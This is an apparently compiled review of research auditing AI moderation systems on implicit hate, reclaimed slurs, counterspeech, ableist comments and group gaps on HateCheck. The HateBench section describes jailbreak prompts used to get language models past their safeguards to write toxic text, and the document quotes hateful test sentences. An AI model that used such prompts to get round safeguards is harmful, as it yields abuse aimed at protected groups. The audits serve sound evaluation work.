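Implicit hate was the largest or joint-largest category of misses for most services, at 19% to 28%. The researchers also disagreed with some of the reference labels, judging that 2% to 13% of the posts counted as wrongly flagged were hateful and that 7% to 12% of those counted as misses were harmless. The published error rates are therefore probably somewhat too high.

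### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested more systems known to be large language models. They compared four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) with Perspective and two moderation services, one from OpenAI and one that Mistral had built on a language model.

The researchers assembled sentences from parts so that every group appeared with the same wording. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and one of about 55 hostile phrases. Most also ended with a phrase inciting hostility or harm. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and they added about 379,000 positive or neutral ones.

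Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from .51 for Perspective to .94 for Mistral's moderation service, with GPT-4o at .57 and Mistral Large at .80. A lower score does not always mean a more lenient verdict, because the services appeared to use different thresholds. Mistral's service appeared to flag sentences that scored above about .63, and OpenAI's those above about .40, so OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored .50 and Mistral's would not.

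The general-purpose models returned a score and a separate yes-or-no verdict, and the score at which the verdict changed varied by group. Claude and GPT-4o classified nearly every sentence containing the most severe anti-Black slur as hate speech, whatever score they gave it. Some of the gaps in average scores may therefore reflect different uses of the scale rather than different decisions.

The gaps between the seven systems also varied by group. For hostile sentences about "woke people", average scores ranged from .42 (OpenAI's service) to .94 (Mistral's service), and for those about Christians from .59 to .97. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the systems' average scores was above .2. The systems agreed most on sentences with certain severe slurs.

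The prompt for the general-purpose models deliberately left hate speech undefined. Some disagreement may therefore be about policy, such as whether hostility towards people with a political view counts as hate speech. A platform using a general-purpose model could settle that question in its prompt, but a platform using a service with a fixed policy could not.

### A slur in a positive sentence

The choice of vendor can determine the moderation outcome, most clearly for sentences such as "All [slur] are great people." When these sentences contained slurs for Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from .86 to nearly 1, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from .02 to .14. OpenAI's averages are far below its apparent threshold of .40, so it would leave most of these sentences up. Claude would flag at least those with the most severe slur. A platform that switched from one system to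 the other would reverse many of these decisions without changing its stated rules.

Fasching and Lelkes count sentences such as "All [slur] are great people" as implicit hate speech. By that standard, Claude is right and OpenAI's service is wrong. But the sentences have no author, and a member of the group could write this one out of pride. In QueerReclaimLex, changing only the assumed author reversed the annotators' judgement on about two-thirds of the posts. Fasching and Lelkes's experiment therefore shows that the two systems treat slurs differently, but not which of them makes fewer mistakes.

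OpenAI's low scores also don't mean that its service handles reclaimed slurs well. In Chance and Chang's audit, Omni-Moderation often scored posts with reclaimed slurs too high. Real posts seldom signal friendliness as plainly as "great people" does.

Positive sentences without slurs caused fewer problems. Their average scores were below .02 for most systems and about .10 for Perspective and Mistral's service. Some of the higher scores are defensible. Mistral's service scored praise for Ku Klux Klan members above .99, and many platforms would want to remove such praise, though OpenAI's service scored it .03. Perspective's average of .60 for praise of "stupid people" looks more like a reaction to an insulting word.

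Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, so its averages for those sentences are less reliable. A broader limitation is that the sentences were built from templates, and people rarely write hate speech that way.

### An earlier audit of wrongful flags

In 2024, Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, had tested five systems on more than 570,000 texts. They looked only at harmless texts and compared each of nine identity groups with the whole collection:

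speech suppression = false-positive rate for texts about the group / false-positive rate for all texts

A value of 2 means a system wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as texts overall. The overall false-positive rates were 19% for OpenAI's service, 20% for Llama Guard 2 and 30% for Claude 3 Haiku. For Perspective and Google, which return scores, the researchers compared median scores instead.

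On comments and tweets, OpenAI's flags had their highest value, 2.19, for texts about non-Christian religions. Llama Guard 2 and Claude had their highest values, 2.33 and 1.97, for texts about white people. Because comments and tweets made up 95% of the collection, these values imply false-positive rates of roughly 42% for OpenAI, 47% for Llama Guard 2 and 59% for Claude. Perspective's highest value was 1.58, for texts about LGBTQ people. Values were usually higher for texts about the more marginalised group than for texts about its counterpart, but race was an exception.

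The collection also included film and television plots, and on these and other longer texts OpenAI's highest value was 6.44, for men. This figure is doubtful. The researchers identified some of the texts about men with a word list that included "dick" and "motherfucker", so part of the result may be a reaction to swearing. In a check against human labels, their method also tagged 25% of the texts that were not about men as being about men.

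Anigboro and colleagues assigned films and programmes to groups partly by using Wikipedia categories such as "LGBT-related films". This broadens the test beyond explicit mentions, but a film about gay characters may not have a gay writer.

### HateBench and its 2026 rerun

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 identity groups, including gay people. They used six instructions for each group, such as "Say something positive about [identity group]" and "Say something toxic about [identity group]", and repeated each request three times. They sent the requests both on their own and inside two "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

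This produced 11,016 samples. Three of the researchers labelled them and discarded the refusals, leaving 7,838. Both jailbreak prompts demanded more than two swear words in every sentence, so some of the praise was full of profanity. More than half of GPT-4's harmless samples contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective wrongly flagged about 54% of GPT-4's harmless samples and 19% of GPT-3.5's.

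*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun with three more models, in which GPT-5-mini, rather than people, labelled the new samples. In the reported results, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful samples about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of about 15%. One of the wrongly flagged samples included the words "I'm glad I'm gay."

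Perspective supposedly flagged 595 samples, but the original method produces at most 324 per group and the extended one 486. After removing refusals, Becker and colleagues list 314 new samples about gay people, of which 44% were hateful. That leaves about 175 harmless samples, so the 508 wrongful flags cannot all have come from this set. Flagging its samples at random would also give a precision of about 44%, not the 15% implied by 508 wrongful flags out of 595.

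Most of the other classifiers in the rerun also produced many wrongful flags for this group, which they had not done in the original results. Becker and colleagues blame their thresholds, which they chose to maximise each classifier's F1. This explanation is weak, because Perspective's threshold stayed fairly close to the original, and BERT-HateXplain, one of the two classifiers whose thresholds changed most, was the only one without the problem. An error in selecting or counting the samples seems more likely, so the 15% is not a reliable estimate of Perspective's precision.

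The original HateBench results are better evidence that Perspective struggled with some text about gay people. Its F1 was lower for this group (.67) than for any other, and "gay" influenced its scores more than any other word. But on human-written comments, its F1 was .80 for gay people and .76 for straight people. The weakness may therefore be partly specific to the generated samples. Many of these praise the group by name, and a service that relies on identity words is likely to flag such harmless text.

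## Counterspeech and quoted abuse

A moderation system that reacts to particular words can wrongly flag people who repeat abusive words to report or reject them. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 made this mistake with about 9% of replies to hate speech, and less precise evidence suggests that some newer models still make it. The mistake probably affects minority speakers more than others, because people who receive more abuse have more of it to report and answer.

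### Using words and mentioning them

Someone who writes "Your accent makes you sound stupid" under a woman's video is using those words to insult her. If she later posts "A commenter told me my accent makes me sound stupid", she is only mentioning the insult. Philosophers of language call this the use-mention distinction. Mentioning includes reporting what someone else said and commenting on a word itself, for example to explain why it hurts.

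An abusive post and a post that quotes it share most of their words, so a system that relies on vocabulary will tend to treat them alike. Quotation marks are little help, since people writing informally often leave them out.

Counterspeech often quotes abuse, but the two categories only partly overlap. The woman in the example is recounting an insult and may not be answering anyone, while a reply such as "Leave her alone" is counterspeech that quotes no abuse.

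### Ninety replies to hate speech

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models distinguish using words from mentioning them. It used pairs of hateful statements and replies by human experts, taken from two existing datasets. A third dataset paired misinformation, much of it about Covid vaccines, with corrections. The longest run of words that a reply shared with the original averaged 3.4 words.

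The researchers gave the texts to three OpenAI models without worked examples. The models decided whether a text used hateful language or only mentioned it and, in a separate task, whether it was hate speech. Older classifiers did only the hate speech task. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/90, so the hate speech test almost certainly consisted of 90 hateful statements and 90 replies.

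| System | Replies mistaken for use | Replies flagged as hate speech | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 18.0% | 25.6% | 13.3% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | not tested | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| Perspective (identity attack) | not tested | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | not tested | 24.4% | 77.8% |

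GPT-4 wrongly flagged eight of the 90 replies, the lowest rate of these systems. With so few replies, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

Gligorić and colleagues concluded that confusing mention with use leads to wrongful flags. For hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies mistaken for use and 4.5% of the others. For hate speech alone, the rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .37). Only GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct showed a statistically significant difference for hate speech, at 53% against 10%.

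The hate speech comparison also has a counting problem. GPT-4's rates correspond to four of 32 replies and four of 58, but it mistook only 18 replies for use in the first task. The other two models' rates imply almost the same split, although they made 16 and six such mistakes. The researchers may have grouped together every reply that any of the three models got wrong. If so, the comparison shows that some replies are hard for language models in general, but not that a model's own confusion causes its wrongful flags.

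Error rates also varied with the group the hate speech targeted. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people, 9.1% for people of colour, 4.8% for Muslims and none for disabled people. These figures must come from a larger set of texts, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of 0.39% for migrants is only possible with more than 250 replies. GPT-4's rate was below 5% for six of the eight groups, so its overall rate depends heavily on which groups a test includes.

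### Teaching the distinction in a prompt

Gligorić and colleagues then rewrote the prompt for the hate speech task. They defined use and mention, stated that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, and added worked examples. They also told the model to think step by step, deciding whether the words were used or mentioned before judging whether the text was hateful.

GPT-4's published false-positive rate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while its recall fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The instruction alone reduced the false-positive rate to 5.4%, and the examples alone to 5.0%.

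The 1.6% rate cannot come from the 90 replies, because it would mean about 1.4 wrongful flags. The published reductions are all multiples of 1/23, which suggests that wrongful flags fell from 23 to four on some other set, still a large improvement. The hateful statements in the datasets were ordinary ones, not abuse disguised as quotation, so the small loss of recall does not show how well the prompt would perform against people trying to exploit it.

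### Tests of newer models

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old. At the 2025 conference that Bernard covered, Gligorić said that language models, including the latest commercial ones, failed to tell counterspeech from the speech it answers in at least 15–20% of cases. Bernard does not name the models, and the figure may refer to errors on the use-mention task rather than to wrongful flags. GPT-4's error rate on replies in that task was already 20%.

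In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song found that MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of four recent models tested, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts (about 16%) that quoted hate to challenge it.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models could follow rules that exempt quotation. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models several rules, one at a time. One rule covered offensive wording but exempted quoted words unless they were repeated, severe or dominant. Another covered the writer's harmful intent and exempted quotation, criticism and reporting.

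On comments from Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 was right about 94% of the harmful comments under the wording rule but only 63% of all comments, so its false-positive rate must have been above 37%. Under the intention rule, it was right about 33% of the harmful comments and 91% of all comments, so its false-positive rate was below 9%. Asking about intention apparently led the model to flag less harmless text, but it then missed two-thirds of the comments that broke the rule.

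The results do not isolate quoted abuse, and the two rules have different reference labels. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each comment on several scales, then applied a formula to the ratings to produce the labels. The formula for the wording rule considers only how offensive the language is and does not separately check for quotation. Some of GPT-5.2's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority view of five human annotators matched the labels 82% of the time for wording and 84% for intention.

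### Why equal treatment can burden groups unequally

A system can treat a given post identically whoever wrote it and still flag one community's harmless speech more often. Let *m* be the share of a community's harmless posts that mention abuse. If the system wrongly flags a share *F*ₘ of those posts and a share *F*ₒ of other harmless posts, then:

community's false-positive rate = *mF*ₘ + (1 − *m*)*F*ₒ

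Suppose the system wrongly flags 9% of harmless posts that mention abuse and 1% of other harmless posts. In a community where 10% of harmless posts mention abuse, it wrongly flags 18 of every 1,000 harmless posts. Where only 1% mention abuse, it wrongly flags about 11. Subtracting one community's rate from the other's gives:

gap = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)(*F*ₘ − *F*ₒ)

The gap disappears only if the two communities mention abuse equally often, or if the system is no more likely to flag a mention than any other harmless post. A better prompt can help with the second condition. If it reduced *F*ₘ from 9% to 2%, the gap would shrink from about seven posts per 1,000 to about one. Swapping group names in a fixed sentence would not reveal this gap, because the test doesn't measure how often each community writes such sentences.

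### Who reports and answers abuse

The formula is arithmetic, but the claim that minority communities have a higher *m* needs evidence. They receive a great deal of abuse. PEN America's *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* cites a 2017 Pew Research Center finding that one in four Black Americans had faced online harassment because of their race or ethnicity. Some people also disclose experiences of racism on social media. Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025) studied how people do this, and say that self-disclosure in general has become increasingly popular there.

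In a survey of 458 US adults by Ping, Kumar and colleagues (*Behind the Counter*, 2024), the 182 respondents who had been targets of online hate speech wrote counterspeech more often than the rest. The difference was about a third of a point on a five-point frequency scale, after the researchers controlled for demographics, motives and social media habits.

Ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation had no significant effect in the same analysis, but the analysis controlled for past targeting. If members of a minority write more counterspeech because they are targeted more, that control would remove the difference. Comparing ethnic groups without the control would test the argument more directly, but the published analysis does not include this comparison.

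However, women in the survey reported more fear of retaliation and a greater emotional burden than men, either of which could discourage them from replying. People who have never been targets also write counterspeech, and they did so more often if they wanted to signal inclusion.

In *Perceiving and Countering Hate*, Ping, Hawdon and Rho (2024) analysed replies that 458 people wrote to hateful posts. Respondents generally found it easier and more satisfying to answer hate against their own group, except when the topic was gender. Because everyone had to write replies, the study doesn't show who writes more counterspeech outside a survey.

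The survey also leaves out people who recount abuse without responding to it. On one neighbourhood-based platform, both human users and five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism.

There is good evidence that models wrongly flag some mentions of abuse and that targets of abuse write more counterspeech. How much this raises the false-positive rate for any minority community is still an inference. Measuring *m* would require a sample of that community's harmless posts, and error rates on those posts could differ from those on replies written by experts.

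### When quoting spreads abuse

A platform might have good reason to remove some quoted abuse. A quotation puts the words in front of new readers, and a slur can hurt them whatever the author intended. Replies can also provoke more abuse. Ping, Kumar and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ernst and others in which counterspeech in YouTube comments often attracted further hateful remarks. But they also cite a 2021 field experiment by Hangartner and others in which empathetic replies led some users to delete racist and xenophobic tweets. Removing all quoted abuse would also remove some useful replies.

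Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people can use the form of counterspeech to harass political opponents or hide their real intentions. They also note disagreement over whether spelling out a slur is acceptable when there is a milder way to refer to it. The speaker's identity may also matter, since the QueerReclaimLex annotators gave recalled slurs a blanket exemption only when the author was in-group.

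In 2023, TikTok banned retaliatory harassment but made an exception for "non-harassing counter speech". In its guidelines for publishers, Facebook recognised the value of challenging ideas and advised them on how to write counterspeech that would not be mistaken for hate speech. That advice makes people who answer abuse partly responsible for avoiding wrongful flags.

A flag on quoted abuse is an error only if the policy permits the quotation, so a moderation prompt needs to be more specific than either rule. The wording rule that Zhang and colleagues tested is one possible compromise. It exempts quoted words unless they are severe or dominant, so a model could correctly flag someone for repeating in full a slur that a stranger had shouted at them.

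## Ableist comments rated by disabled people

Condescending comments may contain no hostile words. Disabled people gave the comment "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" an average toxicity rating of 8.4 out of 10, while Google's Gemini gave it 2.6.

In a 2025 study, three classifiers and three of four language models rated ableist comments as significantly less toxic than disabled people did. However, when asked to rate ableism instead, three of the four language models gave the same comments higher average ratings than disabled people did. In a later audit, newer American models rated ableist comments higher than disabled Americans did on both toxicity and ableism.

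### Two hundred comments

For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 175 ableist comments, mostly from posts on Twitter and Reddit that called out ableism. They classified 113 as implicit, such as patronising praise and invasive questions, and 62 as explicit, such as slurs and threats. They added 25 non-ableist comments, some unrelated to disability and some about the commenter's own condition.

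In the United States, 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people each rated up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism on scales from 1 to 10. Each comment had six or seven disabled raters on average. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 rated every comment on the same scales. Only the human raters received definitions of the two terms. The three classifiers gave no ableism score. They scored several kinds of harm, and the researchers used each classifier's highest score as its toxicity rating so that any kind of harm would count.

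The table gives the mean ratings for ableist comments, then for non-ableist ones. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation with disabled people's toxicity ratings. It is 1 if both sets of ratings put the comments in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Rater | Toxicity | Ableism | Rank correlation, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.34 / 1.90 | none | .36 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 3.39 / 1.34 | none | .56 |
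| OpenAI Moderation | 4.03 / 2.21 | none | .57 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 / 2.97 | 7.73 / 2.61 | .36 |
| Gemini | 5.32 / 1.92 | 5.49 / 1.78 | .51 |
| Claude | 6.50 / 2.53 | 8.23 / 3.62 | .46 |
| Llama | 6.91 / 3.06 | 7.34 / 3.21 | .48 |
| Disabled people | 7.07 / 2.55 | 7.15 / 2.23 | – |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 / 2.44 | 6.19 / 2.25 | not given |

(The paper's text gives lower means for the classifiers. Perspective's 2.60 in the text is the same result as 3.34 in the table, on a scale that starts at 0 instead of 1. The text's average of 2.46 for all three classifiers does not match the table on either scale.)

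### Classifiers

On average, the classifiers scored ableist comments three to four points lower than disabled people did. Differing definitions of toxicity are unlikely to explain the gap for Perspective, because the human raters' definition closely followed Perspective's. The difference in scales is a bigger problem, because Perspective's score is closer to a probability that people would find a comment toxic than to a measure of how toxic it is. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean "mildly toxic".

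Rank correlations avoid this problem because they use only the order of the comments. The OpenAI and Azure classifiers did at least as well on that measure as any of the language models, although the classifiers' mean ratings were much lower. The comparison is rough, since the language models' correlations cover only ableist comments and the classifiers' may cover all 200 comments.

The classifiers' ratings fell further below disabled people's ratings on implicit comments than on explicit ones. For Perspective, the published effect sizes were .97 for implicit comments and .50 for explicit ones. These are only a rough guide, because the test that Phutane and colleagues name cannot give an effect size above about .87, and they did not adjust for the larger number of implicit comments. After that adjustment, the gap is still larger for implicit comments. This is consistent with Hartmann and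 colleagues' audit, in which commercial services tended to miss implicit hate.

### Language models

The language models came closer to disabled people's toxicity ratings, and Llama's mean was not significantly different. On explicit comments, none of the four models' ratings differed significantly from disabled people's. On implicit comments, Gemini's ratings were clearly lower and Claude's slightly lower. The paper also reports a gap for GPT-4, but its test statistic of 1.79 is below the usual two-sided cutoff of 1.96.

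Disabled people and GPT-4 rated some comments very differently. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" a toxicity rating of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

Disabled people gave ableist comments almost identical mean ratings for toxicity and ableism. Claude's mean rating was 1.7 points higher for ableism than for toxicity, and GPT-4's was 1.5 points higher. These models apparently rated many comments as ableist but not especially toxic. A platform that asks a model only about toxicity may therefore miss abuse that the same model would catch if the prompt mentioned ableism.

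Asking about ableism also raised the ratings of some harmless comments. Claude and Llama rated the non-ableist comments significantly higher than disabled people did. One comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur that still affects them. Claude rated it 6.6 for ableism and Llama 6.0, while disabled people gave it 1.33. Because there were only 25 non-ableist comments, a few like this can noticeably raise a model's average.

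### What disabled people thought of the explanations

Another 40 disabled people evaluated the models' reasons for their ableism ratings. They appreciated that the models recognised common forms of ableism and explained them concisely, but many found the explanations generic, clinical or judgmental. Claude's explanation for the comment "You can't have light-sensitive migraines if you're blind" was that the comment treated disabilities as "mutually exclusive or monolithic". A disabled participant pointed out that the comment is wrong because many legally blind people have some vision.

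Participants also objected when Llama labeled a comment "not ableist, but potentially condescending", since they considered condescension a form of ableism. Sometimes the models' judgments were harsher than the participants'. Gemini described a prayer for someone's wheelchair to be taken away as "extremely malicious", while one participant thought the speaker might simply not understand why people need wheelchairs. The models had been prompted to be "candid, blunt, and elaborate", which may explain some of the tone.

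Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, got a more favourable result. Just over 100 disabled people compared GPT-4o's comments on subtle ableism in short stories with comments based on other disabled people's answers. Participants, who believed both came from an AI, agreed with them about equally often, but 44% preferred GPT-4o's comments overall and 23% preferred the human version.

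For the human version, GPT-4o summarised several people's answers and the researchers edited the result, so this was not a clean comparison between a person and a model. The prompt also told GPT-4o to find every ableist phrase. The study therefore shows that a model can explain subtle ableism acceptably when asked to look for it, but does not show that it would notice such ableism while moderating ordinary posts.

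### Raters and models in the United States and India

In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) took 100 of the comments, 85 of them ableist, and compared ratings by 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India. They also tested four American and four Indian models, this time on a scale from 0 to 10. The table again gives the mean ratings for ableist comments, then for non-ableist ones.

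| Rater | Toxicity | Ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.19 / 0.60 | 8.32 / 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.34 / 1.58 | 9.32 / 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 7.57 / 0.58 | 8.98 / 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.06 / 1.60 | 7.61 / 0.70 |
| Nanda | 6.69 / 3.35 | 7.04 / 2.29 |
| Gajendra | 4.84 / 3.16 | 6.98 / 3.91 |
| Krutrim | 5.96 / 1.63 | 6.37 / 0.13 |
| Airavata | 3.69 / 0.87 | 4.01 / 1.18 |
| Disabled people, India | 7.13 / 2.64 | 6.97 / 2.43 |
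| Disabled people, US | 6.55 / 1.58 | 6.47 / 1.12 |

Gemini gave ableist comments the lowest ableism ratings of the four models in the first study. A newer version gave them the highest in this one, so a model family's tendency to miss harm can change.

Phutane and Vashistha conclude that Western models overrate ableist harm and Indian models underrate it. The four Western models did overrate the ableist comments, but they all rated the non-ableist comments below the Indian raters' average. They used more of the scale than people did and separated the two sets of comments more widely. Their high ratings alone are not evidence that they would flag more harmless comments. The Indian models varied more. Airavata rated ableist comments far lower than Indian raters did, while Nanda and Gajendra nearly matched those raters on ableism.

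Disabled Americans and disabled Indians often disagreed about which comments were ableist. "It's amazing how positive you are!" averaged 5.28 for ableism among the Americans and 1.63 among the Indians, many of whom took such remarks as sincere encouragement. "Are you sure your partner loves you?" averaged 0.67 among the Americans, who found it rude to say to anyone, and 8.13 among the Indians, who connected it to the fear of being a burden. The rank correlation between the two groups was .51 for toxicity and .55 for ableism. The correlations of .36 to .57 between the systems and disabled Americans look less poor by comparison, although the two studies used different numbers of comments and raters.

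The researchers also translated the comments into casual and formal Hindi. Indian raters judged them about as harshly as in English, but GPT-4o and Gemini gave much lower ratings in Hindi. In the abstract, the researchers report lower ratings for all the models, although Nanda's ratings did not differ significantly. The Western models' average toxicity rating for "What is wrong with you?" fell from 8.32 to 3.17 in translation. Part of that drop may come from the wording, since the Hindi version can also mean "What is troubling you?"

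### Turning ratings into flags

A platform can still catch a comment that its model underrates. If it flags everything the model rates above 5, it will flag a comment rated 6, even if disabled people rate that comment 9. If the model rated every comment exactly three points too low, lowering the threshold by three points would correct every decision. Lowering the threshold does not help when the model ranks comments in the wrong order.

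Neither study published recall or false-positive rates, but the means and standard deviations in the first one allow a rough estimate. If ratings followed a normal distribution, the share of comments above a threshold *t* would be:

share flagged = 1 − Φ((*t* − mean) / standard deviation)

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. Applying this to the ableist comments gives recall, and applying it to the non-ableist ones gives the false-positive rate. The actual ratings were not normally distributed, so the table only illustrates how much the threshold matters. Perspective's thresholds are on its original scale from 0 to 1.

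| System and question | Threshold | Estimated recall | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | .7 | 2% | near 0% |
| Perspective, toxicity | .3 | 43% | 4% |
| Gemini, ableism | 7 | 23% | near 0% |
| Gemini, ableism | 5 | 59% | near 0% |
| Claude, ableism | 7 | 85% | 4% |
| Claude, ableism | 5 | over 99% | 24% |

Precision would not be very informative on this dataset, because flagging all 200 comments would give a precision of 87.5%. Claude's estimated precision is 97% at a threshold of 5 and 99% at a threshold of 7. In a feed where 5% of comments are ableist, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18% and 50%, respectively.

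Researchers also need a threshold to turn the human ratings into reference labels. With a cutoff of 5, the compliment about being positive is harmful by the American ratings and harmless by the Indian ratings. Flagging it would therefore count as a true positive against the American labels and a false positive against the Indian ones.

### Missing condescension and flagging blunt speech

A model that relies on surface wording can both miss ableist comments and wrongly flag disabled people's own speech. Condescending comments use words such as "gift" and "amazing", while disabled people discussing their own lives may use slurs, clinical terms or angry language. If the model scores this blunt speech as more harmful than the condescension, any threshold that flags the condescension will also flag the blunt speech.

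Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, tested four small models on sentences about autism and found both errors. The models often accepted descriptions of autism as a deficit or illness, even after seeing 58 examples that people had labelled ableist. They also often flagged "aspie" and "autie", which some autistic people use for themselves. The researchers suggest that the models associate medical language with neutrality. They did not publish separate rates for the two errors, so it is unclear which was more common.

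*AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 2,400 Reddit sentences labeled as ableist or not, of which about 10% are ableist. The researchers examined some of the sentences on which the annotators all agreed but the models did not. Llama 3 had wrongly flagged 42 of these, and 29 of the 42 came from discussions within the autistic community. The researchers selected these sentences because the models had made errors on them, so 29 out of 42 is not a false-positive rate, though the full dataset could supply one. It also does not show that Llama 3 was more likely to wrongly flag sentences from community discussions, since the paper does not say how many of the harmless sentences came from such discussions.

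The published F1 scores are also inconclusive. With one of the simple prompts, DeepSeek had an F1 of .58 but a kappa of only .11 with the annotators. With 10% of sentences ableist, an F1 of .58 for the ableist class would normally imply a kappa of about .5, so the published score may be an average over both classes.

*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller comparison, between the judgements of two autistic annotators and those of language models on 15 disputed sentences. The annotators considered someone's story about their mother denying their autism harmless, but DeepSeek-R1 flagged it. None of the models flagged a possibly reclaimed slur that the annotators had noticed. The researchers call these findings exploratory. These studies document both kinds of error, but none reports both how often a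 model misses condescension towards disabled people and how often it flags disabled people's harmless posts.

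## Swapping only the group named: a test on HateCheck

HateCheck, a public test suite, lets researchers measure both kinds of error for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, Muslims, immigrants and disabled people. Most of its sentences come from templates such as "[GROUP] are disgusting", so researchers can change only the group.

Wang and Song ran four recent language models on HateCheck. Two of them missed hateful sentences about women clearly more often than the same sentences about other groups. The models also wrongly flagged harmless sentences about some groups more often than others, but these gaps mostly shrank when the sentences differed only in the group named. That comparison leaves out reclaimed slurs, though, which account for many of the wrongful flags.

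### What HateCheck contains

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose the tests in *HateCheck* by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who worked on online hate at British, German and American organisations. The suite has 3,728 short sentences in 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, such as threats, slurs and insults with altered spelling. The other 11 contain sentences that resemble hate speech but aren't hateful, such as reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and "No [GROUP] deserves to die."

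HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at its members for belonging to it. "You are human garbage" therefore counts as non-hateful, although most platforms would not call it harmless.

Five trained annotators judged each sentence, and their agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of .93. It was much higher than in IYKYK partly because Röttger and colleagues left out types of speech on which people disagree, such as humour. They also removed any template that had produced a disputed sentence, so HateCheck is a test of clear cases.

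Scores on the suite depend on what counts as a flag. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, tested OpenAI's moderation service. When they counted only its hate categories, the service missed none of the 2,563 hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,165 others. When they counted every category of harm, it wrongly flagged 413 of them. Some of those 413 were probably abuse of individuals, which a platform might well want to catch.

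### One template, seven groups

Wang and Song queried DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on 24 and 25 September 2026. The prompt asked whether a text was hateful but did not define hate speech. Each model returned a label, a confidence score and a brief reason.

All four models had a balanced accuracy above .95. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless sentences that a model leaves alone, so it does not depend on the base rate. A high value can still hide many wrongful flags. MiniMax scored .953 and missed almost none of the hateful template sentences, so its false-positive rate was probably about 9%. With that rate and near-perfect recall, only about 37% of its flags would be right in a feed where 5% of posts are hateful. (Ordinary harmless posts should be easier than HateCheck's, which resemble hate by design.)

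To compare groups, Wang and Song used the 421 templates that have a version for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not. They calculated each group's excess error, which is how much more often a model gets a sentence wrong when it names that group than when it names one of the other six. Let *e*(*t*, *g*) be 1 if the model is wrong about template *t* for group *g*, and 0 if it is right. With *T* templates:

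excess error for *g* = (1 / *T*) × Σₜ [*e*(*t*, *g*) − average of *e*(*t*, *h*) over the six other groups *h*]

In one run, for example, DeepSeek classified "I really am just going to murder that woman" as not hateful but flagged the same threat against each of the other six groups. This template contributes 1 − 0 = 1 to the sum for women and 0 − 1/6, or about −0.17, for each other group. If DeepSeek had missed all seven versions, the template would have contributed 1 − 1 = 0 for every group. Excess error therefore measures unequal treatment of the groups and excludes mistakes a model makes with all of them.

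The researchers calculated excess error separately for hateful templates, where an error is a miss, and for harmless ones, where it is a wrongful flag.

### Missed hate against women

The table shows the results for hateful sentences about women. The averages for the other groups are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Missed about women, of 325 | Average missed per other group | Excess misses, percentage points (95% interval) |
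|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | .959 | 30 | 3 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| DeepSeek | .966 | 16 | about 2 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM | .965 | 6 | under 1 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax | .953 | 2 | near 0 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Hy4's recall was about 91% for women and averaged 99% for the other groups. Balanced accuracy did not reveal this kind of gap, since DeepSeek had the highest score and the second-largest gap. Many of the missed sentences were openly hostile. For example, Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening" and "I really can't stand women like you."

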